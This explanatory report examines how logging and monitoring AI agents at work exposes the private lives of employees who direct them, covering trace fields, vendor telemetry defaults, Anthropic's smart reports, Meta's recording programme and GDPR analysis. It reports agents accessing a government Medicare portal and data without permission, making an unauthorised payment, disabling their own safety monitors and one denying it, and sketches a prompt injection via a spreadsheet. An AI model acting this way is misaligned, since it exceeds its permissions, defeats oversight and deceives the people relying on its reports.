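# Monitoring AI Agents at Work and the Privacy of the Employees Who Direct Them

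## What does monitoring an AI agent record about the employee?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, databases, email or a command line. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, and excludes software that only auto-completes code. At work, an agent usually takes its instructions from an employee and often acts through that employee's accounts.

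Agents make mistakes, from misreading requests to deleting databases, so employers keep records of what the agents do. Those records also show what the employee asked for, when, in what words, and how carefully she checked the result. The conflict between supervising the agent and protecting the employee's privacy is now a matter for labour law and data protection law as well as computer security.

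The basic record is the trace, a step-by-step log of one agent run that includes its instructions, model output, tool calls, results and approvals. Traces are a kind of telemetry, the data that software automatically sends out about its own operation. Engineers separate the content of a trace, such as the text of an instruction, from its metadata (which step happened, when, and with what status). A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads traces and flags those that look wrong.

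### One trace from start to finish

In an invented case, Dana works in a payroll department, where Martin is her manager. At 21:47 on a Tuesday, she opens an office agent and types: "The payroll export drops the new starters. Please fix it tonight, I'm at the hospital at eight tomorrow. Send the draft to Priya to check and keep it away from Martin until it works."

The trace starts with a login identity. Every event in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes the time, a session number and, for a user with a Claude account, the user's email address and account number. Dana's instruction comes next. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, describes an identifier that links each prompt to all the events it triggers, so an administrator can reconstruct everything the agent did in response.

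The model also produces reasoning, text it writes while working out a plan. In this example, this contains a guess that the export fails on missing tax codes, a note that Dana will be at the hospital in the morning, and a reminder to leave Martin out. Products differ on whether anyone can log this text. Claude Code redacts the model's extended thinking even when an administrator turns on logging of complete requests and responses.

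A tool call is the model's request to run a program, and its arguments are the exact values the program receives. Dana's agent queries the payroll database for everyone who joined since October and gets back fourteen rows of names, salaries and tax codes. It then changes two lines of the export script and runs it again.

The agent must stop and ask for approval before it takes some actions. For the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the examples of using the network and leaving the sandbox, the closed area where the agent normally works. Dana's agent asks before it sends email. Its first draft is addressed to the whole payroll mailing list, which includes Martin, and Dana refuses. The second is addressed to Priya alone, and Dana approves it after three seconds. The trace ends with the outcome, an export that runs without errors at 22:31.

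The table shows how each field helps someone supervising the agent, such as a security engineer, and what it reveals about Dana.

| Field in the invented trace | What a supervisor of the agent learns | What the field reveals about Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Login identity and time | Whose permissions the agent had and when the run began | Hours: she was working at 21:47 |
| Instruction | What the agent had to do and whom it had to leave out | Health: a hospital appointment. Relations: she trusts Priya with an unfinished draft and wants Martin not to see it |
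| Model reasoning | Whether the agent understood the task | The appointment and the request about Martin again, with the model's interpretation of both |
| Database query | Whether the agent looked only at records it needed | Skill: she may not have found the cause of the fault herself |
| Query result | Which sensitive data reached the model | Little about Dana, but the salaries of fourteen colleagues |
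| Refused email | The agent nearly sent the draft to the wrong people | Relations: she left Martin out on purpose |
| Approved email | A person authorised the message | Diligence: she took three seconds |
| Outcome | The repair worked | Hours and skill: 44 minutes on the task, and still at work at 22:31 |

Several entries in the right-hand column could be wrong. Dana may be taking a parent to the hospital, and three seconds is long enough to check one name in an address line. The trace can lead a reader to such conclusions but often lacks the information needed to correct them.

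### What the default settings leave in

An employer does not automatically hold all of this. Many agent products export their telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the format of such data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the fields for each step of a trace. The ordinary fields cover the type of operation, the model, any error and the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Software that follows the conventions should not capture instructions, inputs, outputs, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless the user opts in. The stated reasons are that such content is sensitive and often bulky, that regulation may restrict its storage, and that an organisation may want different people to have access to operational data and to user data.

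Organisations that do want to record the content have two options under the conventions. They can write it directly into the trace, which suits test environments or storage that already complies with privacy rules. Or they can keep it in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference in the trace, which the conventions recommend for live systems with sensitive data. The accompanying field list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, warns that messages are "likely to contain sensitive information including user/PII data" (PII is personally identifiable information). All of this guidance has the status "Development", and vendors can depart from it.

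The main products stay fairly close to it. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex exports no such logs unless someone opts in, and even then it redacts the text of prompts unless someone also chooses to include it. Claude Code redacts prompts, responses and tool details by default. Current versions of Cowork send only metadata. With these defaults, Dana's exported trace would not include the hospital or the sentence about Martin.

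Turning off content recording would still leave a good deal of information about the employee. Cowork's metadata always includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, and a folder may be named after a grievance or a diagnosis. It also includes error messages, which Anthropic warns can repeat part of the request that caused them. Claude Code records the length of each prompt, every acceptance or refusal, and active time, with the user's keyboard activity counted separately from the agent's work. Codex's events include a snippet of each tool's output, which in a payroll job could show somebody's salary. Even bare numbers can identify someone. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) singled out customers from row counts alone.

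The employer can also change the defaults centrally. In both Anthropic products, turning on collection of prompt text also turns on collection of the model's responses, unless an administrator prevents it. Some older versions of the Claude desktop application send content when nobody has set a policy. Anthropic advises administrators to enable tool details in Claude Code only when the receiving system has approval to hold them, because they can be as sensitive as the session itself. Organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions on request, so an employer whose telemetry contains only metadata may still be able to read what Dana wrote.

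### Why the two records are hard to separate

One cause is that an agent can act under the employee's login. Anthropic attributes every command and file edit in a Claude Code session to the developer who started it, because the agent has no service account (an account that belongs to software). If Dana's agent works the same way, the database log shows her account reading fourteen salaries at night, and only the agent's trace shows that she did not write the query.

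When colleagues call on Claude in a shared Slack channel, it acts under an identity that belongs to the organisation, and Anthropic cautions against using the user fields to work out who called it. Sessions that use a direct API key or certain cloud providers are identified only by an installation identifier and a session number, though Anthropic explains how employers can add the user's identity. An employer could leave names out, but after a leak it would be harder to find out whose request started the run.

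The instruction causes a deeper problem because reviewers have to judge the agent against it. An agent that sends a payroll draft to one colleague and withholds it from the manager could be following a request or concealing its own mistake. The tool calls would be the same either way, so a reviewer needs Dana's instruction to tell which happened. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* argues for logging prompts and approvals on the same grounds, since ordinary security logs mostly show that a process started or a file changed, and security staff still have to work out why the agent acted and what the user intended.

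*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners to reach a related conclusion, that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user meant it to do. A configuration file can list permissions without mentioning a person's life, but people state their intentions in ordinary language and give reasons with their requests. Dana's appointment explains her deadline, and a supervisor might need the deadline to judge whether the agent was right to skip a slow test.

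The log also records how the employee supervises the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight work. The sample is narrow, since 12 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The categories also partly reflect the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run. The researchers did not examine logs, but Anthropic's list of Claude Code events indicates what each form of oversight would leave in a log.

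*A priori control* means setting limits before the agent starts. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode and had barely looked at the configuration. Claude Code logs changes of permission mode, including a switch to the mode that bypasses permission requests, and records when a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again". A supervisor needs these events to know how much freedom the agent had, but sorting them by user also shows which employees loosened the controls.

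*Co-planning* means agreeing on an approach with the agent. Participants drafted plans, broke tasks into small pieces and sometimes wrote the hard part of the code themselves. Metadata records the number and length of their prompts. A long run of corrections could come from a careful engineer or a confused one. Anyone who can read the text of the prompts can see what the employee did not know.

Participants rarely did any *real-time monitoring*, which means watching the agent work and stepping in. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did skimmed it. Claude Code's traces record how long the agent waited for each permission decision, and its events record when a user dismissed a request without answering. Someone who watches closely but types nothing may leave little record of having watched.

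*Post hoc review*, the checking of finished work, was the form participants discussed most. One participant read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The trace includes requests for corrections, tests the agent runs, and when it commits the new code to the project. But if an employee reads the changes in a separate editor, the agent's telemetry doesn't record it, so a thorough reviewer can look careless in the log.

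These records are also poor evidence of diligence because how closely employees check an agent's work depends partly on their working conditions. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard skimming and reliance on test results as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than a person can read. Salerno and colleagues found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task and time pressure, and they caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped the agent's remit. In a workplace, an investigator would find an employee's approval recorded beside each of those errors, and could easily blame the employee for a fault in the agent or in the design of the approval screen.

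### Recording, automatic reading and reading by a person

How far a trace exposes Dana also depends on what happens to it after the run. Claude Code deletes session transcripts from the user's machine after 30 days unless someone changes the setting, but copies in the employer's own systems remain until the employer deletes them. Nobody may ever open those copies, but they could be used in a dispute or appraisal that nobody foresaw on the night of the repair.

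Automatic reading begins when a monitor processes the trace and produces a flag or a summary. *Running Codex Safely* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI does this with its own staff's use of Codex. An AI triage agent inspects tool activity, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions across all internal sessions. It separates expected behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that warrants escalation, and passes its analysis to human reviewers, who can then leave most traces unopened.

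However, the filter selects unusual runs, and an employee's private circumstances are often what make a run unusual. Dana's session combines late-night access to salaries with an email that avoids her manager, so a competent monitor might well flag it. The analyst who then opens the trace will see that the agent did as Dana asked, but will also read about the hospital.

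## Why do employers monitor agents, and who reads the records?

The analyst who opens Dana's trace wants to know whether the agent misbehaved. Others in the company may want the same file for different reasons. The security team might suspect someone has stolen her login, the finance department might ask why payroll's AI bill has doubled, and Martin might wonder how she spends her time.

Employers monitor agents mainly to catch misbehaviour by the agents, guard against security threats from outsiders and insiders, control costs, and measure employees. The table shows which parts of a trace each purpose requires. Security has two rows because an intruder and a dishonest employee leave different signs.

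| Purpose | Fields it needs | Fields it can usually do without | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching agent misbehaviour | Instruction, tool calls and their results, approvals, and model reasoning where the product logs it | The employee's name, until someone has to ask her what she meant | A monitor, then a safety or security reviewer |
| Security against outsiders | Login identity, tool results, and where the agent sent data | How long the employee took over approvals | Security team |
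| Security against insiders | Login identity, instruction, and the files and records the agent opened | Token counts | Security team, then personnel staff or lawyers |
| Controlling costs | Model, number of tokens, product, team and date | All text, and usually names | Finance staff and software administrators |
| Measuring employees | Name, working times, number of sessions, approvals, corrections and outcomes | Most tool arguments and results | Managers and personnel staff |

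An employer that stores full traces for the purpose in the first row already holds nearly everything listed in the last. It can then measure employees without collecting more data, by having someone else read the traces. Privacy lawyers call this secondary use, which means using a record for a purpose other than the one the employer collected it for.

### Catching agents that misbehave

OpenAI has published the most detailed public evidence that agents need monitoring. In July 2026 its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then set up a page to disclose such incidents. By mid-October the page listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). All are cases of misalignment, in which a model ignores its instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. In one, a model downloaded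 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, after its written reasoning had included doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

The case that drew the most political attention involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs broke into a Medicare statistics portal and reached both public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, alleged that it also wrote files to a government server. Investigators were still examining that allegation in late September. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached patients' records, according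 to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

Albanese complained about the delay, and Kobie (2026) quotes him in the title *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. By 26 September, the company had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

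These dates bear on how long an employer should keep traces. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare access, and it discovered the wallet payment of 26 June only in September. A company that deleted its records after 30 days would probably have missed both, unless a monitor had caught them at the time, which is a serious argument for keeping records much longer. But both incidents happened during training or testing, where a trace mostly contains a test task and the model's attempts at it. Keeping such records for a year intrudes little on employees' privacy, while keeping a payroll department's typed requests for that long intrudes much more. The OpenAI cases do not show that keeping those requests would be as useful.

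Two cases from October come closer to ordinary office work. In each, an agent doing an internal coding job at OpenAI weakened a system meant to catch misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

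The first agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat application, and it disabled security alerts. A reviewer who sees only that the alerts stopped cannot judge whether the agent interpreted that instruction too broadly or ignored it. The second agent made its denial to the programmer it was working for, so an agent's own summary of its work cannot replace a log of its tool calls, kept where the agent cannot change it. In both cases the reviewer needs to see the content of the records, including what an employee typed. Neither case required anyone to know how many hours the programmer had worked or how quickly he usually gives approval.

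### Security against outsiders and insiders

An outsider can steal an employee's login and direct the agent, or plant text in a document or web page, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. Suppose Dana's agent opens a spreadsheet containing a hidden instruction to forward the salary table to an outside address. The evidence is then in the tool result that contains the instruction and in the email's destination. Dana's words to the agent matter mainly because they show that she didn't ask it to send the table.

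Insiders are a harder case for privacy. If Dana had asked the agent to copy the salaries and send them to a competitor, the agent would have followed her instructions, and a review of the agent alone would find no fault. The security team would need to know who she was, what she told the agent to do and which records she obtained. Because this monitoring is meant to detect misconduct by employees, the employer cannot leave her out of the records, but it can still decide when an analyst sees her name and who must approve it.

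The same team often looks for misbehavior by both agents and employees. When an analyst opens a flagged trace and finds that the agent behaved properly, the analyst naturally wonders whether the employee did. A system that an employer introduced to supervise software can therefore lead to an investigation of a person that nobody planned.

### From counting costs to measuring people

Vendors charge for much agent work by the amount of text the model processes, and a long run can be expensive. To keep a budget, an employer only needs to know which team used which model, when, and how many tokens it used. Anthropic, for example, sells pooled budgets that give each team one shared limit, which an administrator can enforce without reading what anyone wrote.

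Employers need more information when they want to know whether the money was well spent. A $400 bill for Dana's team could be for repairing the payroll system or for an agent that repeated steps without making progress, and the token count would be the same. Someone or something has to read the transcripts to tell which it was. It is then difficult to evaluate the tool without also evaluating the person using it, since a wasted session may be due to a bad model, a missing permission or a vague request.

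Timing data can also be used both to improve how work is designed and to judge individual employees. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for human input account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, and that Anthropic calls human attention the bottleneck. As an average, the figure is useful for designing work because it suggests that people have too many agents to answer. Broken down by name, it would rank employees by how long they keep their agents waiting, and those who read carefully before approving would rank near the bottom.

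Employers already use timings like this against people in other jobs. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, told the Associated Press that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. Many of her patients had chronic illnesses, and some needed interpreters. Her account appears in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026). In the same article, Wilneida Negrón of the worker organisation Coworker says that many employers are open about their tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them, but that others score and rank staff without telling them clearly.

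### Anthropic's smart reports

Smart reports is the best-documented product that falls between cost control and measurement. It is a feature of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, and is off until an organisation turns it on. It was in beta in September 2026, and Anthropic made it generally available on 28 October. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, as it stood in late October, describes how the feature works.

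An administrator, or someone whose role includes access to usage analytics, picks a team, a period of up to the last 28 days and the products to cover (chat, Claude Code, Cowork or a combination). They can also add their own questions. Claude then reads a sample of the team's transcripts, sorts the work into categories and attaches a cost to each. The report lists the kinds of output the team produced and the most common "pain points", such as failed tools, waits for approval or repeated rework. A reader can click on a category to see its sessions, ranked by cost. Each session has a one-paragraph summary, the date, the product and the type of output.

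Reports hide users' names by default, but an organisation can turn on a setting called "Allow attribution to individual users". Anyone who shares a report can then let the recipients see names too. The system logs each time someone views names or session identifiers, as InternetUA noted in its Ukrainian report *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* ("Claude will show managers when employees are distracted from work", 2026). This log could discourage managers from looking up names out of curiosity, if someone else checks it.

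Two protections are always on. Nobody can put a custom question about a restricted topic, and when Claude identifies a session as involving one, it uses the session only in totals and shows no summary. The restricted topics are:

- protected characteristics such as race, religion, age and disability
- physical and mental health, including pregnancy and medical leave
- union activity, including conversations between colleagues about pay or working conditions
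- harassment complaints, whistleblowing and privileged legal matters
- political and religious views
- personal life, such as family and money
- feelings about a named person, or that person's morale

For personal conversations, Anthropic leaves out individual sessions and names. A manager can see how many conversations there were and what they cost, but cannot open them.

The list does not include individual performance. Anthropic instead tells customers that smart reports "should not be used for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions." The software blocks a manager from asking which team members are discussing a union, but whether a ranking of costly sessions influences an appraisal depends on the manager and the employer's rules.

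Under these rules, the report might list Dana's session under payroll, dated Tuesday, with a summary such as "repaired an export that left out new starters". It would omit the hour and the three-second approval, so it would expose less than the trace does. Her remark about the hospital might lead Claude to treat the session as a health matter and withhold the summary. But Claude might equally treat the remark as a passing detail, so the protection depends on Claude's judgement. If the summary does appear, hiding Dana's name would do little to protect her in a small department where everyone knows who looks after the export.

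Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes a different aim, which is to find work that one team does well with Claude and help others copy it. A report may also reveal that twenty people have been struggling with the same missing database connection, which an administrator can fix in minutes, or that a spending limit is holding someone back. These benefits reach employees directly, but they depend on reading the content of sessions, because a count of failed sessions would not show which connection was missing. One customer, the website company Wix, says each of its reports draws on tens of thousands of sessions. At that scale, the charts reveal little about any one person.

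According to the same announcement, an organisation can let team leads run reports on their own groups. Anthropic's reason is that the people closest to the work can act on what they find. Team leads are also the most able to recognise a colleague from a summary, and they often write that colleague's appraisal.

In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, Wilkins (2026) objects that sorting work by cost and output gives management direct oversight of how efficient employees seem. He doubts that the product's anonymity will hold, noting that readers with ordinary language models easily identified people in an earlier set of supposedly anonymous data from Anthropic. He also suggests a commercial motive, since business customers reportedly bring in 80% of Anthropic's business and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

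The headline goes further than Anthropic's guide supports, because a smart report gives a manager summaries of a sample of sessions, not the chats themselves. Wilkins's worry about efficiency is better founded. The reports also count sessions that produced nothing useful, as InternetUA explains, and *Smart Reports* (2026), an article in the German financial press, likewise covers both the help with AI costs and what managers can learn about their staff's performance. We can infer little from the commercial motive about whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's critics also have support from the company itself, which has said that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, according to Cawley (2026) in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*.

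In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Enterprise can now survey employees inside the application about how the tool is working for them, which could replace some monitoring. Surveys miss problems that employees don't notice or prefer not to mention, but employees decide what to share.

### What administrators can look up

Smart reports give managers a digest, but organisations can also obtain the prompts themselves from the main vendors. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) collects the vendors' statements about this from their documentation. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, audits every interaction with the company's AI assistant, Copilot. It also copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. OpenAI states in its documentation for business customers that its logs capture "Work user prompts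 and agent responses".

Anthropic tells employees on its business plans that their organisation can request exports that may contain their conversations, uploaded files and patterns of use. Even a chat in Claude's incognito mode stays visible to the administrator.

An employer that keeps prompts out of its telemetry may still be able to read them in its archives. Engineers and security analysts usually watch telemetry as it arrives, while compliance staff and lawyers search the archives after a complaint, a leak or a lawsuit. Employers keep these archives partly because the law sometimes requires it.

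This kind of documentation shows what an administrator could do, but not how often anyone does it. Dana has no way of knowing whether anyone has read her prompts.

### Recording employees in order to build agents

Through its Model Capability Initiative, Meta set out to record employees so that it could build better agents. In the systems described so far, the employer records employees as a side effect of recording agents.

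Meta told staff about the monitoring programme in April 2026. *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) describes Reuters reporting that software on the work computers of all US employees would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take periodic screenshots. An internal memo said that agents "struggle to replicate how humans interact with computers" and that employees could help improve the models by doing their daily work. Staff who asked whether they could decline were told they could not opt out on a company laptop. The programme excluded European employees, which Carolan attributes to EU privacy law.

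Meta describes its data collection more narrowly in some respects. A spokesperson said in May that the tool captured inputs "on certain applications", that safeguards protected sensitive content, and that Meta used the data for no other purpose. The company had also said it would not use the recordings to manage performance.

If Meta kept to that, an individual employee had less to fear from her manager than she might under an attributed smart report. Her objection would instead be that agents trained on these recordings might do her job, and Meta was announcing cuts of ten percent of its global workforce at the same time. Carolan uses law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa's term "captured capital" for data that workers give up involuntarily and firms use to automate their work. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that privacy is an inadequate basis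 for regulating this because Meta is more interested in its staff's pooled labour than in any individual's behaviour.

The programme also shows how much an employer's purpose determines what it can leave out. A security team can often do without the employee's keystrokes, but Meta collected them to capture the details of how people work, so removing those details would have defeated the purpose. Meta could still have replaced names with codes, since a model can learn to use a drop-down menu without a record of who clicked on it.

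### Have employers used the records against employees?

Some workers and commentators allege that companies have used figures on employees' AI use to help decide whom to lay off. This is plausible, since the figures are easy to produce and many employers want their staff to use AI more, but it remains unproven. Proving it would require the selection criteria for a particular round of cuts, or the spreadsheet behind them, and employers seldom publish either. Job cuts and recording coincided at Meta, but that does not prove the allegation.

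The evidence on discipline is clearer. Illingworth writes that, as of 30 September 2026, no employer had been shown to have read what an employee typed into a company AI tool and punished them for the contents. The closest examples involve related kinds of records.

In one case, the British telecoms company BT went through three months of Microsoft Teams messages after a single report of misuse at its Dundee contact centre, then dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers responsible "had approached matters with a completely closed mind". An employer that keeps an archive of prompts could search it in the same way.

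In another case, a woman who had brought harassment claims in London used ChatGPT to write her witness statement because she had no lawyer and English was not her first language. The respondents, including the man who had run the business she worked for, objected to her use of the tool. The case shows that an opponent in a dispute may make use of the mere fact that somebody relied on AI. It isn't evidence about administrators' access, because the respondents were not reading a company log.

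The lack of a known disciplinary case is weak reassurance, because enterprise agents are new and the BT employees needed about a year to win. Tribunals also hear only the disputes that employees bring, and an employee may never learn that her manager marked her down after reading her prompts.

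## When may an employer keep these records under the GDPR?

If Dana works in the EU, she can ask her company whether anyone there has read her prompts, and it normally has a month to answer. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which also governs whether the company may keep her trace at all. Some companies doubt that the GDPR covers such records, because the records describe what software did.

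### Are an agent's records personal data?

*Do AI Agents Have Rights?*, an opinion piece in CPO Magazine, argues that it is an overreaction to say, as its author had overheard someone do, that the GDPR prevents a company from monitoring its own developers' coding tools. "Agents are not data subjects," it says, using the GDPR's term for the people that personal data is about. It argues that agents have no dignity, employment rights or expectation of privacy, and concludes that their prompts, tool calls and outputs are "operational telemetry, not personal data deserving protection".

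An AI agent's telemetry can be personal data, even though regulators agree that the agent itself has no rights. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter in a report by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says that nobody should treat agents as legal entities. Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and an account number or online identifier can be enough to identify someone. The definition does not depend on who or what produced the information. An itemised phone bill, for example, is the subscriber's personal data even though a telephone exchange generates it.

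The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads "relating to" broadly. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. It explained in its press release that the law covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The court was applying an older directive, but the GDPR kept the directive's definition of personal data almost unchanged.

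Any one of those links is enough, and Dana's trace has all three. Her instruction relates to her by content because it reveals a hospital appointment. The time she took to approve the email relates to her by purpose if the company records it to see how carefully employees check their agents. A token count relates to her by effect once the finance department uses it to question her spending.

Information about the agent can also be information about Dana. SCL's *CJEU*, a note from a British society for technology lawyers, quotes the court's finding that an examiner's comments can relate to both the candidate and someone else. By the same reasoning, a monitor's remark that "the agent withheld the draft from the manager at the user's request" describes both the agent and its user.

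A more recent ruling concerns records with the names removed. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* describes how the SRB first replaced the names with random codes that only it could trace back to people. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation.

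According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. Dana's view that Martin should not yet see the draft is therefore information about her. The court also held that data with the names replaced are not always personal data for the recipient, who may have no realistic way of finding out whose data they are.

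The GDPR would therefore still apply to Dana's employer if it replaced her email address in the trace with a code, because the employer can look up the code. The coded trace might fall outside the GDPR for a security firm that cannot look up the code. But its text still mentions Priya, Martin, the payroll export and the hospital, and anyone with a staff directory could probably work out who wrote it.

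Some agent telemetry falls outside the GDPR. For example, an agent that checks disk space every night under a service account, on a schedule no individual set, can produce logs that don't relate to any person. The CPO Magazine article treats logs from agents that work for people the same way. Yet it also says that agents may use a user's credentials, and that companies would need to tell employees about the monitoring and explain why it is necessary.

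The piece's practical advice is better than its legal argument. It describes companies that give agents access to sensitive systems and then hesitate to monitor them. The GDPR does not require that hesitation. It requires organisations to keep personal data secure, including the salaries of the fourteen new starters that Dana's agent read. If someone leaked those salaries, the log would help the employer find out how. An employer may therefore monitor its agents, but it has to justify what it records about the people who direct them.

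### Purpose

The employer is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must first state its purpose. The ICO requires organisations to have a clear purpose for information they collect while an agent is running, and warns against purposes so broad that they cover anything the agent might do. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says that using an AI agent "is not a purpose in itself".

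"AI monitoring" would therefore be a poor entry in the payroll company's records. "Detecting and investigating agent actions that go beyond the user's instructions or permissions" would be better, because it helps to decide later which uses of the data fit the purpose. For example, it gives an analyst a reason to compare the addresses on the first draft email with what Dana asked for, but gives Martin no reason to look up how late she was working.

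If the company later wants to use the traces in appraisals, it must decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists factors to consider, including the link between the purposes, the relationship between the parties, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Most of these would weigh against using safety logs to rate employees. Dana had little choice about entering the data, and a poor rating could reduce her pay or prevent a promotion. The AEPD says that people must be told about a new purpose before the new use begins, but telling them does not make an incompatible purpose compatible.

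An employer can also decide from the start to use the records to detect misuse by employees. The AEPD lists control over employees who use agents, "to prevent abuse and bias", among the legitimate aims of keeping traceable records. The payroll company could therefore state a second purpose, such as investigating suspected theft of salary data. It would need to justify that purpose separately, and doing so would not generally permit it to measure how hard Dana works.

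### Legal basis, and why consent is weak

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is one of them, but it is valid only if people give it freely and can withdraw it without suffering for it, so a tick-box on the agent's login page may not be enough. An employee who depends on the company for her income can seldom refuse with confidence, and the EU's data protection authorities regard consent as problematic for most processing at work. The ICO similarly says that explicit consent to the use of sensitive data may be difficult to obtain unless people have a genuine choice.

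Consent would also be a poor basis for security logging, because a dishonest employee who could really opt out would do so before copying the salaries. Consent works better for optional uses. For example, the payroll company could invite staff to donate good sessions to a training library, as long as nobody suffered for declining.

The company could also argue that it needs the records to perform the employment contract, but it can employ and pay Dana without storing her prompts. It can rely on legal obligation where a particular law requires the record, as some logging duties in the EU's AI Act do. A private employer will therefore usually rely on its legitimate interests, and national employment rules may add conditions. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks and usually need a basis in public law.

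The AEPD divides the legitimate-interest test into three parts. The employer must identify its interest clearly, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the employee's interests and fundamental rights do not override it. Security monitoring can meet the first part, because the AEPD accepts that legitimate interest can cover cybersecurity processing that is necessary and proportionate. Necessity is harder to show. If the payroll company could have caught the wrongly addressed email by checking its recipients, it would struggle to argue that it needed to keep every prompt from every employee to catch such mistakes.

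In the last part of the test, the employer has to count the recording itself as an intrusion. The AEPD distinguishes risks, which may never happen, from what it calls critical impacts, which are certain. Its example of a critical impact is a record of all of a person's communications. A leak would do further harm, but the record affects the person's rights even if nothing leaks. So the payroll company cannot pass this part of the test just by encrypting its archive.

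The hospital appointment raises a separate problem because it is health data. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data and other special categories, such as trade union membership, unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not an exception. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU held that one sensitive item can bring a whole set of data under the prohibition if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection.

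Dana's sentence may not count as health data, since it does not say who is ill or whether anyone is. However, an employer that stores free text from thousands of people will end up holding some health data. An exception might cover particular records, such as those the employer needs to defend a legal claim, but a general archive of prompts is hard to fit under any exception. The AEPD suggests automatic filters that detect special categories of data the task does not need. A filter could remove the mention of the hospital from Dana's sentence and leave "please fix it tonight", which is usually all a reviewer would need.

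### How courts and regulators have weighed monitoring

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) gives the fullest list of factors to weigh. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, decided the case under the European Convention on Human Rights. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his brother and fiancée. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

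The Grand Chamber found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. He knew about the ban, but the company had not told him in advance how extensive its monitoring would be or that it might read his messages. The court said that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

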